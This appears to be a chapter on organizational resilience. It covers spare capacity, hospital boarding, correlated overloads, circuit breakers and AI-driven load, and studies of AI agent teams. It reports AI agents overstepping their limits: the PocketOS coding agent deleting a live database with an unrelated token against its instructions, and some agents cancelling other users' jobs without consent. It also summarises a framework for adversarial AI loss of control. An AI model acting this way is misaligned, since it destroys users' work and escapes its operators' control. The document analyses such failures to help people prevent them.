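A company can settle some of these questions in advance with an automatic limit based on queue length. The limit works without a busy person having to notice the problem, whether the extra load comes from customers, another team or an AI system. However, it treats every case over the limit the same way, even one that is the first sign of a large fraud. Somebody therefore needs the authority to make exceptions and enough free time to look at the cases being turned away.

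## Borrowing capacity from other teams and systems

When a team can't refuse or postpone enough of its work, it can sometimes borrow capacity from a neighbor. The neighbor might lend people or equipment, delay a project of its own, or give the team authority to make a decision that normally needs approval. In Woods's theory, every unit eventually needs such help because none can manage its risk of saturation alone.

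Because delays grow so steeply near full load, a quiet team can greatly shorten a busy team's delays by lending it a little capacity, with little effect on its own. Suppose the payment company has a refund desk as well as its dispute desk, and each can close 10 cases a day. The dispute desk receives 9.5 cases a day, so a case takes 2 days on average. The refund desk receives 5, and a case takes 0.2 days. If the refund desk lends a tenth of its capacity to the dispute desk, the average time for a dispute falls from 2 days to 0.67, and the average for a refund rises from 0.2 days to 0.25.

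This assumes that borrowed help is as good as the desk's own. Suppose instead that the helper closes 1 dispute a day, but the specialist closes half a dispute less each day because of the time spent explaining the work. The desk's capacity then rises only to 10.5 disputes a day, and disputes take 1 day. If the helper closes only 0.3 disputes a day and needs the same amount of explaining, capacity falls and disputes take 3.3 days. A team should therefore ask people who already know the work, or ask early enough to brief them.

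### What makes lending possible

Neighboring teams have to notice the strain before they can relieve it. The payments chart stayed flat, so it didn't show them the strain. If they had been able to see how many engineers were free, the product team would have known to postpone its release without anyone having to stop work to ask.

The lender also needs a reason to help. Woods (2019), in *Essentials of resilience, revisited*, added reciprocity to his list of what separates systems that cope with surprises from those that collapse. In a reciprocal arrangement, a unit gives up something now and trusts its neighbor to do the same when their positions are reversed. The refund desk loses 0.05 days per case when it lends and would gain 1.33 days if it were the busy one, so it comes out ahead even if it receives help only once for every twenty times it lends.

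A manager who judges each desk by its own speed will still see refunds taking 25% longer and may stop the lending. Reciprocity also gives a desk that never gets busy no reason to lend, so someone above both desks has to set a shared target or order the transfer.

Woods also added initiative, the freedom of local staff to act without waiting for instructions. Waiting for approval lengthens the response lag, so the team needs a larger reserve to last until help arrives.

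In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods gives the example of a transportation firm's response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The firm made hundreds of movements a day, often at short notice. As the storm approached, it gave more authority to the people closest to the work and relaxed its cost controls. It also brought staff from different departments together in temporary command centers so they could see how one department's decisions affected another. The firm had built these arrangements beforehand because surprises were common in its ordinary business, which makes it an unusually favorable case.

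The command centers addressed the danger that teams acting on their own initiative would interfere with each other. For example, if two product teams notice that the payment database is slow and each restarts a different part of it, they may undo each other's repairs. Woods therefore treats having initiative and managing it as separate requirements.

Hospitals can also spread reserves across levels of management. For *Multi-level strategies to achieve resilience for an organisation operating at capacity*, Miller and Xiao (2007) interviewed six people who allocated resources in the surgical unit of a trauma hospital, including a director, schedulers and charge nurses. Patterns of emergency admissions on several timescales influenced decisions most at three levels of management, and staff planned buffers at more than one level. For example, a charge nurse might keep a colleague free for the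 next few hours, while a scheduler leaves gaps in tomorrow's operating list. If the nurse's reserve runs out, the scheduler can postpone an operation and release its staff. Six interviews in one unit are good evidence that people plan this way, but they can't show how many overloads the buffers prevented.

### How wards fill an emergency department

Emergency departments often have to keep patients already admitted to the hospital because no ward has taken them yet, which is called boarding. Petrie's *Crowding, Karenina, and Complexity* describes boarding as by far the most significant factor in emergency-department overcrowding.

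Suppose 5 patients an hour arrive at an emergency department with 30 beds and each needs 4 hours of treatment, so they occupy 20 beds on average. If one patient an hour then waits there 10 hours for a bed on a ward, the waiting patients occupy another 10 beds. The department has no spare beds for a busy evening, even though its doctors and nurses are treating people as quickly as before.

The wards may be acting sensibly from their own point of view. At one hospital that Stephens and colleagues describe, the intensive care unit delayed or refused patients until the emergency department had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatments. A rule requiring one nurse for every intensive-care patient may have encouraged this. The unit had gained authority over when to accept patients, but the emergency department was still responsible for them while they waited. Research cited in the study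 found that critically ill patients did worse when their transfer was delayed.

Stephens and colleagues call it a defensive strategy when a unit protects its own capacity for maneuver by taking some from another unit or restricting what that unit can do. Defensive strategies can provoke other defensive strategies. One emergency department responded to delays by moving admitted patients into the wards' hallways without asking. Others sent work to neighboring hospitals by turning ambulances away, which some regions forbid. Wards also hide beds by keeping reservations they don't yet need.

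At best, these moves shift the same shortage around the hospital. They can also make it worse, a pattern Woods and Branlat call working at cross-purposes. For example, wards may delay admissions to protect their capacity, but end up with less of it if waiting makes patients sicker. If each of 24 daily admissions stays in the hospital 2 hours longer as a result, that uses 48 extra bed-hours a day, or two beds.

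An emergency department can also reorganize on its own. In one, psychiatric patients often waited a long time, so the department created a separate area where a single nurse could monitor up to six of them. This made better use of its staff but did not help the psychiatric wards, where budget cuts had caused the delays. At weekends, when insurance policies made admission difficult, the department also freed space by relaxing its standards for discharging mental health patients, which shifted risk to them.

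Another emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas for boarding, and in return the wards agreed to supply the nurses and treat the area as one of their own. The emergency department got its staff back, and the wards got somewhere to put patients when their beds were full. Stephens and colleagues give no waiting times from before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They suggest that planning the shared area in advance helped, because each side could predict what the other would do.

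A refusal isn't always selfish, because an intensive care unit that accepts a patient when it has no nurse to spare may endanger the patients already there. Stephens and colleagues leave open whether defensive strategies sometimes give the better result. In the hallway case, one study found that the patients fared no worse. These examples come from different hospitals and illustrate a classification, so they are better evidence of how wards and emergency departments hinder each other than of how often.

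Someone senior could watch how capacity is distributed and step in when one unit has much less than the rest. Woods (2013), in *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs*, proposes a form of governance that regulates this capacity across several centers of authority. But wards can misreport their capacity. If managers take beds from any ward that reports spare ones, wards have another reason to hide them.

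### When every neighbor is overloaded at once

Even teams that are willing to help can't lend capacity when they are overloaded themselves. Suppose a company has ten teams and each is overloaded 10% of the time. If the overloads are independent, all ten teams are overloaded together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion periods. If a single shared cause drives every overload, all ten are overloaded together once in every ten periods.

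Even a much weaker shared cause causes most of the harm. Suppose an event overloads every team in 1% of periods, and the teams' other overloads are independent and slightly rarer than before, so that each team is still overloaded 10% of the time.

| | Independent overloads | Shared cause in 1% of periods | Shared cause behind every overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given team is overloaded | 10% | 10% | 10% |
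| Average number of overloaded teams | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten are overloaded | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that an overloaded team finds the other nine overloaded too | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10 | certain |

The average is the same in every column, so a manager who tracks only how often teams are overloaded can't tell which column applies. Tracking how often they are overloaded at the same time would help, but it might take a long time. If each period is a day and the shared event has a probability of 0.1%, the company would expect to see it about once in three years.

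A cloud provider outage is an obvious shared cause of disruption. The AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted many companies at once, and Woods points out that outages at Microsoft Azure and the internet company Cloudflare followed within about a month. He describes such an event as one breakdown that deprives many seemingly unrelated organizations of critical services.

Dependence on the same AI model would create the same problem. Suppose ten banks use one model to screen payments for fraud, and an update makes it flag thousands of legitimate payments. Each bank needs extra people to review them, and none has any to lend. A contract with a second AI provider helps only if that provider uses a different cloud and has room for everyone who switches. If the failed provider handled 60% of the market and the backup has room for another 10%, most of the failed provider's customers won't be able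 to switch.

AI agents that share a model can also overload a shared resource even when nothing has failed. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents running on a GPT model a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't converge on one road.

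In mixed groups, people partly compensated for this by taking the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Variety among the travelers therefore kept some of the capacity in use, although most of the benefit went to the people.

Small differences between agents can have a similar effect. Experiments can test this by changing only what each agent reads. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs when every agent had the same information. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number, so the improvement came from the variety.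 Another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition, so the method doesn't always work. It also can't protect agents from an outage at the company that runs their model.

### AI agents as lenders

AI agents have some advantages as lenders of capacity. A company can start twenty more agents in minutes if its provider has spare computing capacity, and agents don't get tired. But a good lender also has to notice trouble outside its own task and respond, which agents working in teams often fail to do.

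*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, using the same model for every agent in a comparison. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case was fatal.

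The instructions required a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. A program that met the cost target could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

Teams tended to give up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so the team missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A company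 therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or from a test of the team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

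That adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. Another AI model recorded these behaviors from the transcripts and had access to each program's final score, which could have influenced what it recorded even though it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The evidence from attempts to fix the problem is more convincing, because the researchers changed the teams' instructions and ran each version about 30 times per model. Having agents review each other's code didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

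Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable in both tasks. Unlike the other coders, the safety lead had permission to act outside its own assignment. Coders who stayed within their assignments were arguably following instructions, and a company may not want every agent to rewrite the others' work. Giving the authority to one agent limits that risk, but the company then depends on that agent's judgment.

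### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

The agents in the sepsis task all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent serves a different person and all the agents draw on one limited resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody, in 77 simulated scenarios. The table gives the results for two Claude models when teammates could message each other.

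| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

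In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs, and the budget couldn't cover all the jobs. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from fewer than three active agents per team to fewer than two. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding an agent to lead the team improved the results at every size. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

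The clinic task is closer to lending, because an urgent patient could get an appointment only if a routine patient gave one up. Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients on a later day and left the routine appointments alone. In some scenarios the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, so knowing about the need wasn't enough to make the agents act on it.

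Paliskara and colleagues clearly told the agents not to substitute anything for a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both did better than the coordinator, but the coordinator didn't receive the instructions and might have improved too.

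Messages can also be seen too late to matter. In a task where agents placed group orders, the agent that completed the purchase had been sent the relevant request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in view in at most 67%. A software check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while trying again without the check fixed 46%. An alert about load likewise helps only if the neighbor sees it before committing its capacity elsewhere.

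Researchers can repeat a simulation many times and change one thing, which nobody can do with a hospital. Simulations can therefore show that a team lead or a new rule improves results in a particular task, but not how often agents in real companies face such conflicts. In both studies, the researchers deliberately made it impossible to satisfy everyone. A more direct test of lending would give one agent a surge of work while its neighbors had time to spare, vary whether the neighbors could see the surge, and measure how much they helped and what their own users lost.

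Such a test would also need to record whether the lender agreed. In the computing task, agents running on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a company that looked only at total value would prefer agents that take capacity without asking. The researchers whose computing jobs were canceled would object, as would a ward that finds an extra patient in its hallway, and they might start hiding their spare capacity too.

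## When an AI failure moves faster than people can respond

Every response that depends on people takes time, including help from a neighboring team. Somebody has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it, and then the remedy takes time to work. These five stages make up the response lag. A circuit breaker has a shorter lag mainly because its designers did the diagnosing and deciding in advance. The table gives plausible times for human responses and circuit breakers.

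| Stage | On-call engineer | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Diagnosing | 6 minutes | none |
| Deciding | 2 minutes | none |
| Acting | 1 minute | 1 second |
| Taking effect | 3 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Total | 15 minutes | 10 seconds |

The engineer can prevent a collapse only if the total is shorter than the time left until saturation. An earlier alert, like the capacity-triggered one in the flight simulator, shortens only the first stage. A shutdown button would save less than a minute. Letting the engineer shut a program down before anyone knows what is wrong with it could save most of the eight minutes that diagnosing and deciding take.

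### When harm keeps doubling

Suppose an AI agent's mistakes spread from one system to the next. The harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every 5 minutes, and the company can absorb 100 units. After t minutes the harm is 2^(t/5), which reaches the limit after about 33 minutes. If help takes 15 minutes to arrive, the company has to call for it by about minute 18, when only 12.5% of its capacity is used. In the earlier example of a disturbance that grew at a steady rate, the last safe moment to call came when 70% of capacity was used.

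More generally, if harm doubles every d minutes and the response takes L minutes, the share of capacity in use at the last safe moment is

2^(−L/d)

| Harm doubles every | Limit reached after | Last moment to call the engineer | Highest safe setting for the circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33 minutes | minute 18 | 98% of capacity |
| 1 minute | 6.6 minutes | 8 minutes before the failure starts | 89% of capacity |
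| 10 seconds | 66 seconds | 14 minutes before the failure starts | 50% of capacity |

If harm doubles every minute, the engineer can't arrive in time even if the alert sounds immediately. Extra capacity hardly helps, because doubling the limit to 200 units adds only one minute. The company would have to be able to absorb 32,768 units of harm for the engineer to arrive just in time.

Because its lag is short, the circuit breaker can also hold off until the harm is large and unmistakable, which avoids interrupting the service for every small irregularity. An engineer facing the 5-minute failure has to act on much weaker evidence.

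Some real failures do their damage at a steady rate rather than growing exponentially, and others do all of it in a single step.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, trading software at the US stockbroker Knight Capital malfunctioned. The software wasn't AI, but it acted on its own and much faster than the people in charge of it. The US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

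Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new release reused a setting that switched the old code on. The old code was originally able to stop when an order was complete because it counted the shares it bought. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code, so it now kept running after an order was complete.

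When the market opened at 9:30, the server began turning 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes Knight bought and sold 397 million shares, which left it with $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but the account mixed trades from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't display the limits it was supposed to help them watch. The program kept trading while they looked for the cause.

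Knight made matters worse in one attempted repair by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old code on those servers too. Undoing a recent change is normally a sensible response to a sudden fault, but it failed here because the staff misunderstood the fault and the program was still connected to the market while they experimented.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such guidance, they could have stopped the program before diagnosing it. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, but the program handled only about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, compared with about 10% for Knight as a whole.

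An automatic limit could have stopped the trading even sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate that morning, positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped trading after about 80 seconds, and the loss would have been about $14 million if it had grown in proportion to the positions. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown because it already had them for some of another group's trading strategies.

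### A five-second pause

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 offers some evidence of what a circuit breaker can do. US share prices were already down that day, and shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5% further within minutes. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a severe, temporary shortage of buyers in both the stock and futures markets.

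At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically stopped trading for five seconds in the E-mini, a widely traded futures contract based on an index of large US companies. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The software pauses trading when it calculates that a chain of these sales would move the price outside a preset range, in this case 6 points.

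The price rebounded after the five-second pause. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure eased and buyers returned, even though the large automated sale that regulators blamed for the crash continued until 2:51. Five seconds is a long time for trading programs but too short for anyone to investigate a market. The pause apparently worked by interrupting a feedback loop, without anyone having to understand why prices were falling. We can't tell from one event whether prices would have recovered without it.

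The pause also didn't protect everything connected to the E-mini. About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price, and a few traded for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in individual shares. Some observers thought it attracted buyers, while others thought it sent sell orders to exchanges still trading at full speed, pushing prices down further. Regulators didn't settle the question in their preliminary report, but they soon required all US exchanges to stop trading a share together for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

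### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the service. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realizing that it also gave access to live data.

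The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted the hosting company, Railway, within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but far too slow to interrupt the agent. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

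Railway did recover the data, and Tom's Hardware dates Crane's announcement to April 27. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a Railway employee explains that people who deleted data through the company's website already had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its command by another route, which deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route. If it had done so earlier, Crane's ten-minute response would have been quick enough to stop the deletion.

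The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that instructions are only advisory and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the limits. The incident shows that a company can't rely on such instructions to stop an agent, though one incident can't show how often agents break them. Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens with narrower access were available. Railway says they were, but admits that its setup process made it easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

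Other companies may not get their data back. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season, the product of months of work, from a production server.

### Putting capacity in place beforehand

If a failure can do its damage before people can respond, whatever limits the damage must already be in place when the failure starts. This fits the more general principle in Woods's theory that responding to surprise requires "preparatory investments". But the theory doesn't cover which investments work best against fast AI failures.

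Engineers can restrict an agent's permissions to limit how much harm it can do. A token that could only manage web addresses would have protected the PocketOS database. Engineers can also make actions reversible so that the harm isn't permanent, delay actions so that people have time to cancel them, or add a circuit breaker that stops the activity.

The first three have an important advantage over the circuit breaker because they don't have to detect a problem. The narrow token would have blocked the deletion whether the cause was a confused agent, a careless engineer or a thief. Such measures can protect against some failures nobody has imagined.

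Delays and narrow permissions also have drawbacks. A 48-hour delay is fine for deleting a database but too long for blocking a stolen credit card. An agent with few permissions can't improvise much, so it may be unable to help in an emergency that its designers didn't foresee. A company could keep permissions narrow and let an engineer widen them during an incident, but then the agent has to wait for the engineer.

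People's capacity to adapt still matters after the fast part of a failure is over. Nobody could have stopped the agent in nine seconds, but Crane and his customers kept the rental firms open by finding booking information in payment records and emails, which nobody had intended as a backup. This was graceful extensibility, and it worked because those records and emails survived.

### Circuit breakers for accidents and escalation for adversaries

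Similar ideas appear in plans for much larger failures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for cases in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so society has to make its systems harder to take over beforehand. If it is extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

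Several AI systems might react to each other so quickly that people can't intervene, even though none of them is trying to escape control. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases like this, because the trouble should stop once the breakers separate the systems. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and may work around each countermeasure. For these cases he recommends graduated measures, with a higher level of authorization for each step. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

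He also divides incidents into three classes, according to how drastic a response they justify.

| Class | Justified response | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to closing one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the threat |
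| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, international coordination |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links between them | Shutting down power and industrial production |

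The PocketOS accident would fall well short of the framework's definition of loss of control, because the agent stopped by itself and the damage was limited. Nobody has tested the proposed framework on a real catastrophe, so it is useful mainly for the distinctions it draws.

A circuit breaker should be quick to reset, but Gruetzemacher wants systems to restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay there until someone has confirmed that the cause is gone. Otherwise the failure may resume.

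Accidental and adversarial failures are harder to tell apart at speed. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes trying to find a fault in their own software, and working out whether an AI system is acting deliberately could take much longer. Graduated measures also require authorization at each step. If an adversarial failure doubled every minute, it could pass its limit before officials had agreed on the first step. It is probably safer to trip a local circuit breaker first and classify the incident afterward. Gruetzemacher allows for something similar in extreme cases, where he thinks circuit breakers with very high thresholds might suit both accidental and adversarial failures. But he warns that circuit breakers are generally a poor choice for Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

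The framework leaves out detection, and Gruetzemacher says a response should work even when detection is poor. That may be true of cutting off a whole data center by hand, but it can't be true of an automatic circuit breaker, which does nothing until it detects something.

### What circuit breakers miss

A badly chosen limit can make a circuit breaker useless. The US had market-wide circuit breakers on the day of the flash crash, but Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that none were triggered. The fall was too small or too brief for the limits regulators had set.

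China made the opposite mistake in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker, which closed the stock market for the day after a 7% move, was triggered twice in its first week. Regulators then suspended it, saying that it wasn't the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, 2016). According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer. The threat of a halt may also have encouraged investors to sell before the market closed. Economists disagree about how strong this effect was, but *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and contributed to volatility.

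The choice of measurement matters just as much for AI agents. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A circuit breaker that stopped any agent after 100 deletions in a minute would have acted within a quarter of a second. The same breaker would not have helped PocketOS, where the agent deleted everything with one command.

Automated responders can also take actions that would suit a different situation from the one they are in. In his December 2025 slides, Woods takes up a warning about literal-minded machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950. Such a machine can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so actions that make sense according to the model may do harm in reality. The PocketOS agent's explanation fits this description, since it said it had assumed that the deletion would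 affect only the test copy. An AI model's account of its actions isn't reliable evidence of what caused them, but the deletion would have been fairly harmless if it had affected only the test copy.

The warning applies equally to safety mechanisms. During the AWS outage, health checks took working equipment out of service, which would have been the right response if the equipment had been broken. AWS has since promised a limit for its load balancers that in effect puts a circuit breaker on the failover. Cockpit safety systems similarly misled crews in some of the incidents that Rayo and colleagues re-analyzed.

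One safety mechanism can set off others. On August 24, 2015, safeguards delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Funds holding those shares kept trading, but investors had no current share prices to judge the funds' prices against. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the prices of some funds plunged, which triggered 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in just 327 funds and similar products. The delayed openings can't fully explain the volatility, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also volatile, even though those shares had opened on time.

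### When stopping causes harm

Stopping a service creates more work. Suppose the payment company normally receives 600 payments a minute and can process 700. If a circuit breaker stops the service for ten minutes and every customer tries again later, 6,000 extra payments are waiting at the restart. They take an hour to clear, and if impatient customers send duplicates, the backlog may never clear. The help desk also has to help customers whose payments failed.

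Stopping a faulty system in a hospital or power grid can be worse than letting it run. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if the breakers are compromised, but disconnection isn't a safe default for equipment that keeps patients alive. He acknowledges that shutting down critical infrastructure could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it. In Woods's terms, a shutdown uses up other units' capacity for maneuver, so those units need spare capacity.

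A company that has taken all these precautions is still exposed to several kinds of fast, novel failure. An agent with permission to send email could disclose a confidential file, and an undo button can't reverse the disclosure once the recipient has read it. A fraud-screening model could start making a new kind of error while approving payments at its usual rate, so a circuit breaker that measures the rate would not trip. Agents at many companies could each stay within their own limits while together overloading a service they all use. And where stopping a system is dangerous, operators may be unable to interrupt a failure safely even when a circuit breaker correctly detects it.

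A fast AI responder might cover some of these gaps, since it could diagnose an unfamiliar failure in seconds instead of relying on a preset signal. This is the best reason to doubt that all the capacity for handling fast failures must come from fixed rules. The responder would still need authority and working tools before the failure began. It could also misinterpret the situation in the same way as the failing system, especially if both ran on the same model, and a mistaken responder with broad authority could do a lot of damage in nine seconds.

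### Failures that leave time to respond

Many AI failures are slow enough for people to handle. For example, a support chatbot may give slightly worse advice each week as a company's products change. Gruetzemacher's framework includes "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over years and people lose the skills to manage without it. A circuit breaker is a poor remedy for slow capture because no sudden change would trip it.

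A failure that unfolds in minutes can come from faults that were there long before. Knight's loss took 45 minutes, but the defective code had been on its servers for seven years, and the faulty installation began five days before the crisis. On the morning of the crisis, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Looking for hidden faults and acting on early signs can therefore be as valuable as a faster shutdown.

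With a slow failure, the main risk is that nobody notices it or feels any urgency. If harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every week, it reaches 100 units after about 46 days. On day 23, halfway through that period, it is still below 10 units, and people may be working around the failure without telling anyone.

Legal reporting deadlines are too long to help officials interrupt a failure that unfolds in minutes or seconds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Knight Capital's failure took 45 minutes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and it probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident.

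For the failure that doubles every week, the choice between the two deadlines could determine whether officials respond in time. Suppose the developer discovers the failure on day 20 and officials need two weeks to respond. A report after 72 hours reaches them on day 23, with more than three weeks left. A report after 15 days reaches them on day 35, with only 11 days left, so their response comes too late.

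A report can also be useful after a fast failure is over. Other companies may be running the same model with the same fault, and a warning three days later gives them a chance to narrow its permissions before it fails for them too.

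## When AI systems multiply the demands on the people who oversee them

AI can overload the people responsible for it even when it works well. An agent that writes sound code, or a scanner that finds real security flaws, still creates work for the people who check the results, and it can create that work much faster than they can do it.

### GitHub runs short of capacity

GitHub is a website where programmers store software and work on it together. In October 2025 the company began working to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. In a post that April, GitHub (2026) said the main reason was a sharp increase in programming with AI agents since December 2025.

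GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that monthly commits rose from a high of 1.4 billion as of April to 2.9 billion by August, while merged pull requests, those that projects accepted, rose from 90 million a month to about 130 million.

GitHub (2026) counted ten incidents in its availability report for April, compared with two to six in each of the previous six months. The increase is weak evidence that the agents were to blame, because of the two incidents GitHub explained in its post, one was a software error that undid changes projects had already accepted, and the other was an overload that probably came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

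The link to growth is stronger in August, when three of five incidents came from a lack of capacity (GitHub, 2026). On August 6, the service that runs automated tests and other jobs was so close to its limits that a routine update overloaded it by briefly taking a few machines out of use. The incident lasted nearly eleven hours. On August 26, a burst of activity hit a database that was already near its limit. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker there, so engineers had to restrict incoming work by hand, and at first they set the restriction too loosely.

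GitHub's outage of August 17 lasted nearly eight hours. Record traffic overloaded part of one data center, and users couldn't log in. A hidden bug in VS Code, a popular code editor, then made it resend failed requests. Hochstein's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) quotes GitHub's figures for one login service, where traffic rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. The engineers couldn't fix millions of copies of the editor during the outage, so they blocked the requests at GitHub's end and let them back in gradually. Hochstein points out that they could do this only because they already had the controls to block one type of request.

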